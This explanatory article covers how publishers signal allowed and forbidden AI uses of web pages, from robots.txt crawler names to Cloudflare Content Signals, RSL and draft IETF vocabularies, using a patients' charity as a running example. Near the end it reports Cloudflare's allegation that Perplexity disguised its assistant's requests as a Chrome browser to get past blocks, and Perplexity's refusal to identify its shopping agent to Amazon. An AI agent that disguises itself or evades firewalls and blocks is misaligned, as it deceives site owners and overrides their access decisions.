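# Purpose-specific restrictions on documents used by AI assistants

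## How an AI assistant uses a document

An AI assistant, such as the widely used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text a word or part of a word at a time. The model's output depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts by running the model over large amounts of text. This adjustment is called training. It includes fine-tuning, the later and smaller rounds of adjustment that a company makes to a model it already has.

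A model can also work on text it was not trained on if the text comes with the request. An assistant can find a web page and add its text to the model's input, a step called retrieval, which companies also call grounding. Anything the assistant does with the page while it answers, such as quoting or translating it, is run-time use and does not change the model's parameters.

Some publishers want readers to find their pages through an AI assistant but do not want the pages in anyone's training data, so they publish with purpose-specific restrictions, which are terms that allow some uses of a document and forbid others. A publisher can state such a term as a usage signal, which is machine-readable and sits outside the text (in a file on the website, for instance), or as a usage notice, which is a sentence in ordinary language inside the document.

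Suppose a patients' charity publishes a patient's story under the patient's real name, with the notice "may be read, indexed and translated; no AI summaries; no AI training" below it. A reader asks an assistant to translate the page into French and then, in the same conversation, to summarise it. The provider (the company that runs the assistant) may train its models on users' chats. These two requests are enough to take the story through nearly every part of the system.

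### Crawling and robots.txt

The provider may collect the story with a crawler long before any reader asks about it. Crawlers are programs that follow links across the web and save the pages they find. Website owners use robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of the site, to tell crawlers which pages they may visit. Martijn Koster devised the method in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in 2022.

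The file consists of groups. Each group opens with the name of a crawler, or with an asterisk that stands for every crawler without a group of its own. Below the name come the paths on the site that the crawler may or may not request. Where two rules fit the same address, the longer and more specific rule wins. If the charity keeps its patients' stories in one folder, it could write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
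Disallow: /stories/

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI, and OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search feature. The charity has asked OpenAI not to crawl the stories with GPTBot but has allowed it to use OAI-SearchBot.

The rules in a site's robots.txt file are only requests. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022) says that crawlers are "requested to honor" them and that they are "not a form of access authorization". A site that needs to keep a program out has to use a password or some other real barrier. The rules only cover which program may request which address, and the format has no way to permit or forbid translation, summary or training.

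Companies got round this by giving each purpose a crawler name of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, divide the work in the same way:

| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Building search results | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot |
| Fetching a page for a user | ChatGPT-User (robots.txt rules "may not apply") | Claude-User (follows robots.txt) |

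The last row covers user-initiated fetches, which are page requests an assistant makes because a user asked for the page or set a task that needs it. The two companies treat these requests differently, so a charity that blocks every name in the table would stop Claude from fetching its story for a user but might not stop ChatGPT.

If a site admits both OpenAI's search crawler and its training crawler, OpenAI may crawl the site only once and use the results for both purposes, to avoid fetching the same pages twice. The crawler's name then no longer shows which uses of a page are allowed, so OpenAI has to track that in its own records.

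Standards writers now build on the distinction between acquiring a document and using it. In IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), the working group on AI preferences agreed to keep the two strictly separate. Robots.txt and access controls govern how a company gets the content, and preferences about use govern what happens afterwards. An earlier draft from the group, IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), adds a separate "content-usage" line to robots.txt, next to the lines that allow or refuse crawling. The group is still debating what "training" and "search" should mean in such a line.

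Google already lets site owners refuse the use of their pages for Gemini without leaving Google Search, by putting the name Google-Extended in robots.txt, as the trade journalist Luis Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Google-Extended*. Google's crawlers still collect those pages. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a shared version, based on *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a draft by the Anthropic engineer Kevin Kelley that has no formal standing at the IETF. A site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group with a purpose, `__usage_ai-training`, in place of the crawler's name. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027 and that Google intends to follow early that year. OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" in *Making it easier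 for websites to express AI training preferences*. Anthropic has begun to recognise the signal and is extending it across its services, but a rule naming ClaudeBot overrides the shared one.

A signal named for one purpose can cover different uses at different companies. At Google, Rijo reports, the training signal also keeps a site out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages, which is a run-time use. The charity's notice covers five uses. The charity can put its permission to index and its refusal of training in robots.txt, but it can't use that file to let assistants translate a page while forbidding them to summarise it.

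### Index and cache

Once a provider has the page, its software prepares the page for search. It typically cuts the text into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a user types a question, the software computes an embedding for the question and looks for the passages with the closest embeddings. Many systems also match words. A model computes the embeddings, but its parameters do not change in the process.

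The provider's servers now hold the story as a saved page, a set of passages and a set of number lists. Outsiders see little of this, though a person who searches may see a title and a snippet. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its web search tool has one operation that returns titles, addresses and snippets from an index, and another that returns a cached copy of the whole page. Neither goes to the live web by default. OpenAI offers developers both a live search and a search of saved web content.

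It is harder to establish how long these copies last, because OpenAI and Anthropic describe their crawlers but do not say when they delete a page. OpenAI needs about a day to adjust its search results after a site changes its robots.txt. Anthropic treats a new block on ClaudeBot as a sign that the site's "future materials" should stay out of training, but does not mention earlier copies.

Splitting the text into passages can separate the charity's story from the notice below it. If the software stores the story in eight passages, the notice may be only in the eighth, and a search that returns the second and third will miss it. The robots.txt file won't be in any of the passages, since it was never part of the page. Unless the provider's software records the site's preferences with each copy, they are lost at this point.

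### Retrieval, translation and summary

When the reader asks for the French translation, the assistant either takes the page from the index or cache or makes a user-initiated fetch from the charity's server. The charity can see only the fetch, which appears in its server log under the fetcher's name. The reader could also copy the story from a browser and paste it into the chat. Then no crawler is involved and robots.txt doesn't apply. Participants in the IETF meeting had a similar worry, that users could bypass a site's controls on crawlers by pasting a web address into a model.

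All of these routes put the text in the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take as input for one reply. The window also holds the reader's request, earlier turns of the conversation and the provider's instructions. The model may receive only part of a long page. OpenAI lets developers choose whether the model receives a low, medium or high amount of material from a search.

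The model then produces the French version, followed by the summary. Both are the same operation, in which the same parameters process the same story and generate words one after another. Only the reader's request differs. There is no separate translation module that a provider could leave on while disabling a summary module. The second request doesn't need another fetch either, because the story is already in the conversation. Any control the charity applies when the story is fetched can therefore act only before the translation, when nobody has yet mentioned a summary.

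The model retains nothing from its context window after it finishes a reply, but the software around it keeps the text and supplies it again at each new turn. OpenAI keeps the relevant content of uploaded files accessible for the life of the conversation and shows it to no other user.

### Logs and memory

The conversation is a new document containing the reader's requests, a complete French translation and a summary that the charity did not want anyone to make, and often the original text. Outsiders know what happens to the conversation mostly from the providers' own help pages.

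According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a regular chat stays in the account until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI makes exceptions for chats it has already separated from the account and for legal or security needs. These exceptions have mattered in practice, as when OpenAI had to explain to users how a court order in its dispute with *The New York Times* affected the data it kept. Temporary chats do not appear in the history, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. A file that the user has saved separately, such as the French translation, remains after the chat is deleted.

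Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training on them and for 30 days if not.

Other users cannot see the chat, but people working for the AI company may. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and outside contractors to look at user content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Google also uses human reviewers for Gemini, including some from its service providers. A reviewer who has never visited the charity's site may therefore see the patient's name in a French version that the charity has never seen.

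Memory lets an assistant save details from one conversation and use them in later ones. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from the chats they came from, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memory. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for another 30 days. For the charity's reader, a memory might only note their interest in a certain illness, or it might also include something about the patient.

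If users turn on browser memories in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, the company's servers summarise web pages as they visit them, without a request. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, the company deletes the page contents straight after summarising them and the summaries within seven days, keeping only short facts that the user can view and delete. Filters should keep out private material such as medical records, but OpenAI does not specify whether they would catch a patient's story on a public page. If they did not, a reader could trigger an AI summary of the story just by opening the charity's page.

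Users have nearly all the controls in these systems. They can delete a chat, choose a temporary one or turn memory off. The charity and the patient have no account where they can do this.

### Later training

The last step may come months later, when the provider picks material for training. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, chats from individual accounts may go into training unless the user opts out, and chats from business accounts stay out unless the organisation opts in. Even after a user opts out, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply may send the entire conversation into training. A reader who had opted out could therefore hand over the whole story by giving the French translation a thumbs up.

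Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement. If the user has agreed, the company may train on the entire conversation. It excludes raw content from connectors, which link Claude to services such as Google Drive, unless someone has copied that content into the chat. Whether a passage can be used for training therefore depends on how it entered the conversation.

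The charity's robots.txt has the same problem. OpenAI promises that pages which refuse GPTBot will stay out of training even when an Atlas user agrees to share browsing data. It does not repeat that promise for pages a user attaches to a chat, which follow the user's chat setting instead. So a page may be closed to the training crawler and still reach the training data through a reader's conversation. Members of the IETF working group pointed out that some retrieval systems feed users' interactions back into training, and the group agreed that, under a future standard, a refusal of training should apply in those cases. Determining how often run-time use leads to training, and by what paths, requires separate technical evidence.

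A cached page or a chat log is a file that somebody can delete. After training, whatever remains of the story is spread through the model's parameters, for as long as the company uses that model or others built from it. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says models "do not store text like a database", which correctly describes the format but does not settle how much of a given page a model can reproduce. Anthropic will not use a deleted conversation for future training, but the deletion does not change a model that has already learned from it.

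### Two questions about the notice

The charity's notice first raises the factual question of whether the system can tell these uses apart. It would have to classify a request for the main points in French as a summary and a request for the full text in French as a translation, although the same model does both. It would also have to carry the "no AI training" restriction from the foot of a web page through an index, a conversation and a log to the software that assembles the training data, perhaps months later.

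The other question is whether the assistant should follow the notice at all. The charity wrote the terms alone, and the reader never agreed to them. A person may summarise a public page for a friend without asking anyone, and the reader may feel entitled to the same help from a program. The patient, whose name and illness could be exposed, is not part of the conversation and may have told the charity the story on an unwritten understanding. People disagree first about who or what should decide which uses are proper: the publisher, the reader, the purpose declared when the information was collected, or the norms of the setting in which the patient first shared it.

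## The case for letting publishers set terms for each use

Most publishers put pages on the web for people to visit and read. According to *aipref update*, a blog post on the IETF's AI preferences group, many sites aim "to reach an audience of humans", and advertising shown to that audience often pays for the site.

Search engines suit this arrangement. A search engine copies the page but shows only a title, a line or two of text and a link, so a reader who wants the rest has to visit. Publishers object to two newer uses. When a developer trains a model on a page, the site gets no visitor. When an assistant answers a question from the page, the reader may get everything they wanted without opening it. The patients' charity may sell no advertising, but it also wants visits, because a reader who opens the story can find the helpline and the donation form.

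The argument for letting publishers decide starts from their existing power to take a page down or put it behind a password. If a publisher can only allow every use or refuse them all, it has to accept uses it objects to or disappear from search, and readers may lose the page. Separate terms for each use let it keep the page open. The publisher may also know things that readers and AI companies can't see, such as what a patient agreed to when a charity wrote down their story. And it can state its terms once, before anyone asks, where every company's software can find them.

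Publishers also have income at stake, because AI companies pay some of them for licences. The right to retrieve pages while answering has become an important part of some of these deals, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*. If a publisher cannot refuse this use, AI companies have little reason to pay for it.

The argument is stronger for training than for run-time use. The charity can refuse training without taking anything away from the reader who wants the story in French, but if it refuses summaries, it stops a particular person from getting help with a page they are free to open. It then has to explain why its interest should outweigh theirs.

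### Crawler names, Content Signals and RSL

Publishers' oldest tool for separating uses is the crawler name. A site can turn away GPTBot and admit OAI-SearchBot, as the charity did. This works only if the company runs a different crawler for each purpose and the site owner knows all the names. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, by Knight-Georgetown Institute director Cooper (2026), describes how site owners have to keep updating a growing list of names. The charity could use an asterisk to turn away all other crawlers, but that would also block any search crawler it hasn't named.

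Crawler names do have one advantage over the newer formats. A company that follows a "Disallow" rule for its training crawler never requests the page, so it has no copy that could later end up in the wrong place. Under the newer formats, the company can take the page and is then asked to limit how it uses the copy.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, introduced one such format in September 2025. Its Content Signals take up a single line in robots.txt:

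```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no
```

The search signal covers building an index and showing links with short excerpts, but not AI-written summaries. The ai-input signal covers giving the page to a model while it answers a request, and ai-train covers training and fine-tuning. A site can set each signal to yes or no, and leaving one out neither grants nor refuses that use. The line above is close to what many publishers ask for, because it allows search and refuses the two uses that bring the site no visitors.

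Cloudflare also manages robots.txt files for customers who turn that service on, which covered about 3.8 million domains when it launched the signals. For these sites it set `search=yes` and `ai-train=no` and left out `ai-input`. These customers therefore refused training but took no position on the use of their pages in AI answers, perhaps without having considered it.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets publishers set a price as well as restrict uses. A group of publishers and technology companies, including Reddit and Yahoo, backed the format in September 2025, and version 1.0 followed in December. The publisher writes a licence in a structured file and puts the file's address in robots.txt. The licence lists permitted and prohibited uses, in categories much like Cloudflare's, and can require, for example, a credit with a link, a fee for each crawl, or a fee each time a model uses the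 page in an answer.

RSL lets a publisher offer terms, while the other formats only let it refuse. A newspaper might charge for use in AI answers and still appear in ordinary search for free. Pricing is of little use to the charity, which probably wouldn't accept payment to allow summaries. An RSL licence can also link to further terms in ordinary language, and the charity could write its rule about summaries there, but a crawler that only processes the structured part would miss it.

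### The IETF vocabulary

Each of these formats comes with its own definitions, so "search" can mean one thing in a Cloudflare file and another in someone else's. The IETF's AI preferences group is trying to agree on one set of meanings that any format could use. Keller and Thomson (2026) edit the text, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, which reached draft 08 in September 2026. It has three categories of use, each with a short label for machines:

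| Category | Label | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI training | `train-ai` | "Using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model" |
| AI use | `ai-use` | Using an asset "as input to a generative AI model", unless the user directly provided it |
| Search | `search` | Applications whose main purpose is "to select assets and direct users to the location of those assets" |

An asset is any digital file or stream of data, such as a web page. A generative model is one that people use to produce text, images or other content. Keller and Thomson exclude models that only classify, rank or score, even if they also output written reasons. So a company that trained a spam filter on the charity's story would not be doing "AI training" in this sense.

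A use counts as search only if each result links to where the page came from and any excerpt helps the user judge whether the result is relevant. Summaries do not count, but translation, transcription and text-to-speech can, because they make results more accessible.

A publisher can allow or disallow each category, or say nothing about it, in which case a company that processes the statement treats the publisher's preference as unknown. This matters because most pages carry no statement at all. Keller and Thomson take no position on what a company should do when the preference is unknown. A cautious company could treat it as a refusal, but a less cautious one could treat it as permission.

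The group's companion draft on attachment, which IETF published separately, provides the "content-usage" line that carries these values in robots.txt. A site that wants search traffic and refuses training would write:

```
Content-Usage: search=y, train-ai=n
```

Small mistakes in the format can void or reverse a site owner's stated preference. Only `y` and `n` count as answers, so an owner who writes `train-ai=no`, as in Cloudflare's format, states no preference about training. A capital letter in a label, as in `Train-AI=n`, makes the whole statement unreadable and leaves every category unknown. If a label appears twice, the last value applies, so `train-ai=n, train-ai=y` gives permission.

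A company may also receive several statements about one page, for example one in robots.txt and another in the HTTP header, the technical information a server sends with a page. For each category of use, the use is disallowed if any statement disallows it. If none disallows it and at least one allows it, the use is allowed. Otherwise it is unknown. Companies can agree on another way to settle conflicts, and a contract between the publisher and the company would usually override any of these statements.

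When a company uses a page in a search application and meets the conditions on links and excerpts, the publisher's search preference overrides the other two. A publisher that allows search therefore also allows the company to train models on the page, including generative ones, if the company uses those models and their outputs only for search.

Search companies have a reasonable argument for this rule. Modern search engines depend on trained models to rank pages and interpret queries, so a company might be unable to include a site in search if the site refuses all training. But under the rule, refusing training no longer keeps a page out of every model's parameters. The company must also keep each model trained under this permission out of its other products for as long as the model exists, and publishers cannot tell from the search results whether it has done so.

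### The charity's notice in this vocabulary

The charity's notice reads "may be read, indexed and translated; no AI summaries; no AI training". The vocabulary has no term for a person reading the page and doesn't need one. Permission to index the page for a search engine corresponds to `search=y`, and the ban on training corresponds to `train-ai=n`, which has an exception for search models. A search engine may also show the title and an excerpt in French, since the search category includes translated search results.

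The reader, however, asked an assistant for the whole story in French. The assistant's main purpose here is to answer the reader, and a complete translation does more than help someone decide whether to click a link. The translation therefore falls under `ai-use`. The summary falls there too, because both requests put the same text into the same kind of model. The charity has three ways to fill in this category, and none of them matches its notice:

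| What the charity writes | Full French translation | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| `search=y, train-ai=n, ai-use=y` | allowed | allowed |
| `search=y, train-ai=n, ai-use=n` | disallowed | disallowed |
| `search=y, train-ai=n` | unknown | unknown |
| *Its notice in ordinary language* | *allowed* | *disallowed* |

The charity can't solve this by inventing its own labels. If it wrote `translate=y, summarise=n`, software that follows the draft would have to ignore both. New categories need another IETF standard, which must also define how they overlap with the existing ones. That would be hard here, because a shortened French version of the story is both a translation and a summary.

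The categories are this broad partly by design. Keller and Thomson aim to define uses by concrete, observable outcomes, without describing the internal workings of any system. This approach would still allow a finer division, since translation and summary have different outcomes. But the group has had difficulty agreeing on one category for AI use, and it would have more if it tried to list every request a reader might make.

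The wording also doesn't clearly cover every step of an assistant's work. Computing embeddings for the story appears to be neither AI training nor AI use, because the embedding model outputs lists of numbers, not text. It isn't clearly search either if the provider is building the index for an assistant that answers questions. Under that reading, a refusal of `ai-use` would take effect only when the assistant passed the stored text to its language model.

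If the reader copies the story from a browser into the chat, the reader has directly provided it and `ai-use` does not apply. The group has not decided whether giving only the page's address also counts. The training category has no exemption for text that users provide, so if the provider later trains a generative model on that chat, that is AI training under the definition. But pasted text does not carry the publisher's preference, so the people assembling the training data might never learn that the charity had refused.

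### From one AI category to three

The vocabulary has changed considerably in less than two years. An early proposal, IETF's *Short Usage Strings for AI* (2025), used strings such as `ai=n,search=y`, in which `ai` covered everything AI-related. Draft 03 of the group's own vocabulary, in September 2025, had categories for training and search but none for an assistant that reads a page to answer a question. Draft 08 has the `ai-use` category for this. The editors also dropped an earlier list of exceptions and now treat the reasons for disregarding a preference as outside the document's scope.

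According to Cooper, the group has nearly agreed on a definition of AI training, apart from some wording. The definition of search took longer and caused more heated arguments, but members have now mostly agreed on it provisionally. They revised both definitions after meeting in person at the end of August 2026. They still disagree about the third category, which has been called "AI use", "inference" and "grounding" at various times.

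The group has not agreed on any part of the draft, according to a note at the front that is repeated in the sections setting out the categories and the three values. Publishers thus have a fairly stable term for training, the use they most often refuse, but no settled term for AI answers, which increasingly compete with their pages for readers.

### The shared training token

Robots.txt has a practical obstacle to new lines such as "content-usage". Google's software ignores lines it does not recognise, as Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. Such a line has no effect until the companies rewrite the software that reads it. The shared training signal of 30 October 2026 avoids the problem, because it is an ordinary group that existing software can already process. Kelley calls the purpose in its first line a policy token. The charity could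 write:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /leaflets/
```

With this group, the charity permits companies to train on its leaflets and asks them not to train on its other pages. A crawler may still fetch the patient's story. An asterisk group never applies to the token, so a publisher that has turned away all crawlers for years has stated no preference about training until it adds a group like this one.

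The token borrows its definition of training from the IETF vocabulary. The four companies that back it have attached different consequences to it:

| Company | What a refusal covers | If the site has also set a rule for that company |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Training Gemini, and using pages from its search index in Gemini's answers | A rule naming Google-Extended decides |
| Microsoft | Training | A setting on a single page overrides robots.txt |
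| OpenAI | Training | OpenAI has not announced which rule decides |
| Anthropic | Training | Rules naming ClaudeBot go on applying until Anthropic's support is in place |

Google's reading follows from its earlier decision to make Google-Extended a single switch for both training future Gemini models and grounding Gemini's answers in pages from Google's search index. Google will treat a refusal in the shared group as a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the site has set Google-Extended itself. In a post quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026), Google's John Mueller points out that sites that specifically allow Google-Extended can appear in Gemini's answers and receive clicks from them. That permission also covers training, so a publisher can't have its pages in Gemini's answers while keeping them out of Gemini's training data. In the IETF vocabulary, this combination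 would be written as `ai-use=y, train-ai=n`.

AI Overviews and AI Mode, the generated answers inside Google Search, have a separate control in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners to manage how their sites appear in search. This control does not affect ordinary search ranking, as PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* explains, and it does not affect training. The charity may therefore need two Google settings to keep its story out of generated answers, one in robots.txt for the Gemini app and another in Search Console for Search.

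Microsoft separates the uses that Google combines. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes one setting for training and another for grounding, so a site can refuse training while Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, still cites its articles. Grounding is allowed by default. A third option allows it in Microsoft's own products but not in the service Microsoft sells to other businesses. This option distinguishes a company answering its own users from a company reselling the material, a distinction the IETF vocabulary does not make.

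Microsoft also lets publishers set a training preference for an individual page, in a tag or HTTP header, which overrides the site's robots.txt. Under the IETF draft's ordinary rule, the strictest statement would apply. Suppose the charity refuses training in robots.txt, but an old template on one page still allows it. The IETF rule would keep that page out of training data, while Microsoft's would allow training on it. Microsoft's rule makes exceptions easier but mistakes more harmful.

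Some publishers could lose protection without realising it when they move to the new settings. Many now keep pages out of Microsoft's AI products with two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, which will stop applying to training and grounding on 1 March 2027. Pages without a new preference by then will default to allowing grounding until Microsoft crawls them again. The older tags can stop working sooner, because Microsoft will ignore them across a whole site once it finds either new preference on any page. Sasson warns that a publisher updating its pages a few at a time could therefore remove protection from the rest. Sites that still use the older tags on 15 December 2026 can record a temporary grounding preference, which expires on 30 September 2027.

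Suppose the charity adds the shared group, refuses training on the stories and changes nothing else. Once all four companies have carried out their plans, they should keep the page out of their training data. Google would also stop supplying the page from the index to Gemini, while Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude could still translate and summarise it. The same term would have two different results for the patient's story, and neither would match the charity's notice.

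### Publishers' objections

Some publishers' representatives have criticized the token. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on technical standards for publishers, objects that the companies backed the draft together before the IETF had reviewed it, which Springer calls "the antithesis" of the standards process. Springer also reads the draft as treating training as permitted until a site refuses. Strictly speaking, a site without the group has stated no preference, but the difference may be small in practice, because a company that trains unless it finds a refusal will train on the page either way.

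Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites, calls the token "window dressing". The companies have not promised to stop buying material from third parties that copy websites, or to stop using public collections such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. A publisher's refusal can have little effect if the companies get the same text from these sources. Bannister still sees some use in the token, calling it "one other arrow to put in your quiver". Abu-Fadel reports both objections and adds that Meta has not committed to the token.

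The token's most important omission for the publishers' argument is a search preference. The companies behind the token include Google and Microsoft, which together account for almost the entire web search market. Cooper argues that these two could have used the draft definition of search to offer a simple way to allow search while refusing training. Instead, the token covers the use on which the group had come closest to agreement, while the industry has shifted its attention to how models use pages at run time.

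Cooper also thinks the token may become the standard in practice whatever the IETF decides. If the largest companies process it and site owners change their files to match, other formats will have to be compatible with it. The group may still adopt Kelley's draft or merge it into its own attachment draft. By the end of November 2026, neither Google nor Microsoft had changed its timetable.

Publishers' bargaining position depends on these few companies, and some members of the working group have wanted to discuss that. On 25 November 2026 its chairs ruled sustained arguments about competition law out of scope, as Nottingham (2026) announced in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*, though members can take such concerns to the IETF's lawyers. The ruling may help the group finish its definitions, but it leaves regulators to decide whether a search company may tie several uses together.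 By June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had already imposed a binding requirement on Google to give sites a control over AI features in Search, and Google was testing the setting in Search Console, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*.

### Whose terms are they?

The case for letting publishers set terms assumes that whoever sets them has a good claim to do so, but none of these formats checks that. Keller and Thomson warn that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from a particular server. It could reflect the views of the author, the site's owner, a hosting company or several of these at once. A freelance photographer whose pictures appear on a newspaper's site usually cannot edit the newspaper's robots.txt, but any permission the newspaper gives there would cover the pictures too.

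Publishers may also give permission in a contract without noticing. According to Sasson's site, Meta's commercial terms of 30 October 2026 let the company crawl the sites of businesses that use its products and train AI on those sites. The IETF draft lets contracts override usage signals, so a business that refuses training in robots.txt may already have agreed to it by accepting those terms.

The patient in the charity's example has even less control. The draft lets different parties make statements about the same page, and the strictest one applies, so a patient's refusal would override the charity's permission. But the patient controls neither the server nor the page and has nowhere to put a refusal. If the charity later decided that AI summaries would bring it more readers, it could quickly change its signal, and the patient would have to persuade it to change the signal back.

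## The case for treating the assistant as the reader's tool

Nobody needs the charity's permission to read its public story aloud to a relative, translate it for a neighbour or tell a friend the main points. An organisation that publishes a text lets people read it and does not normally get to choose how. On this view, an AI assistant that translates the story for one person is software that helps them do something they were already free to do, and a "No AI summaries" restriction is an attempt to control how people read.

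Readers' software has long changed pages to suit the reader. Browsers let people enlarge text, hide images or translate the page, and screen readers turn it into speech for blind people. The charity wrote its notice before it knew who would read the story or why, so it couldn't weigh any particular reader's need against its own.

The argument depends on who translates the story. If the reader uses an assistant to translate it, the charity's terms apply only if they bind the reader, who never agreed to them. If the provider makes the translation and delivers it, the provider looks more like the publisher of a French edition, and the charity has a better claim against it.

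### Disabled readers, archives and research

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, opposes much of the IETF's work on these questions. In June 2026 its lawyer Tori Noble argued that the proposals would give website operators "veto power" over many uses that benefit the public, including accessibility tools, archives and investigations by journalists. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026) criticises two working groups, the AI preferences group and Web Bot Auth, which is developing a way for programs to prove their identity to a site cryptographically. Noble accepts that this could protect sites from bots that overload them, but warns that sites could also use it to admit only approved or paying programs.

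The concern about disabled readers applies to the charity's notice. For a reader who can no longer follow a long text after a stroke, a summary may be the only way to read the story. If the assistant fetches the page, `ai-use=n` disallows that summary along with everyone else's. The draft vocabulary's allowance for accessibility doesn't help, because it applies only to search. The draft leaves copyright exceptions for disabled readers untouched, but a provider whose software simply follows the signal would still deny the reader a summary.

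The argument fits archives and research less well. The Internet Archive saves pages years before anyone asks for them, so it is hard to call its crawler one reader's tool. None of the draft's three categories clearly covers keeping a historical copy. Noble's worry applies more strongly where a site uses identity checks to block every unapproved program, because an archive could then lose access when a publisher wanted to keep out AI companies.

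EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in a court case about Perplexity's shopping agent, gives examples that are closer to reading. ProPublica's journalists wrote a program that posed as an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. Researchers used automated browsers to send enquiries to Airbnb hosts, who were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. In both cases, people used software to look at pages for their own purposes, which the website might well have refused to allow.

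Keller and Thomson's AI preferences draft lets each recipient choose whether to follow a preference, so "veto power" overstates what the draft does by itself. But Noble points out that the signals could become legally binding in some jurisdictions, which would narrow that choice.

### Requests that a user sets off

Most of the large companies already apply the reader's-tool argument to user-initiated fetches. Google says that its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a user requested the fetch. These include Read Aloud, which reads web pages aloud, NotebookLM, which works from sources the user supplies, and Google-Agent, which browses websites and performs tasks on them. Google gives Google-Agent the same exemption as Read Aloud, even though Read Aloud is close to a screen reader and Google-Agent may choose for itself which pages to open.

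OpenAI makes a more tentative exemption for ChatGPT-User. It used to describe robots.txt as covering all three of its main agents, but later removed ChatGPT-User from that sentence, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may visit a page when somebody asks it a question, so the user doesn't have to name one. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT-User requested forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had blocked it by name. That is consistent with OpenAI's stated policy, though site owners who wrote those rules might not have expected it.

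Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, also says its fetcher, Perplexity-User, generally ignores robots.txt because a user made the request. Anthropic, whose Claude-User follows robots.txt, presents the decision as belonging to site owners.

The companies disagree about what robots.txt is for. The protocol addresses crawlers, and ordinary browsers don't consult it, so a company has a reason to ignore the file if it regards its fetcher as a kind of browser, and to obey it if it regards the fetcher as its own robot. Convenience probably matters too, since users get annoyed when an assistant can't open a page they have asked for. Anthropic accepts this inconvenience to its users. If the charity blocks Claude-User to prevent summaries, Claude also can't fetch the page for a reader who only wants the permitted French translation.

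### Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of getting around websites' blocks on its agents. Some Cloudflare customers had blocked both of Perplexity's declared agents, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, in robots.txt and with firewall rules, and complained that Perplexity could still reach their pages. According to *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Cloudflare set up new websites that search engines had not indexed, refused all crawlers there, and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity's answers included details from the pages. Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity disguised its requests as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser when a site blocked its declared agents. It took Perplexity off its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

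Perplexity replied that its assistant fetched pages because users had asked about them, and that it didn't store those pages or train on them. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase, an outside company that runs browsers in the cloud, for Perplexity's own.

Cloudflare's own staff asked the questions in its test, so the requests were user-initiated, and the test doesn't show that Perplexity was crawling those sites on its own account. The reader's-tool argument can defend a fetcher that ignores robots.txt, which is only a request, but it is a much weaker defence of one that evades a firewall. A firewall rule is a real barrier, and a program that changes its name to get past it is deceiving the site's owner. Defenders can answer that sites able to recognise assistants will block them, and that readers will then lose the tool. That is a reason to limit what sites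 may block, but it only weakly justifies disguising the assistant.

### Amazon and Perplexity

A similar dispute over identification reached an American appeals court in 2026. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an Assistant that can search Amazon and buy things through a user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon had said that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. Perplexity declined to include a name in the Assistant's requests that would let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart.

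On 9 March 2026 the district court granted Amazon an injunction. It found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation whether or not users had given theirs (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Perplexity appealed, with support from EFF, the browser maker Mozilla and the American Civil Liberties Union, among others.

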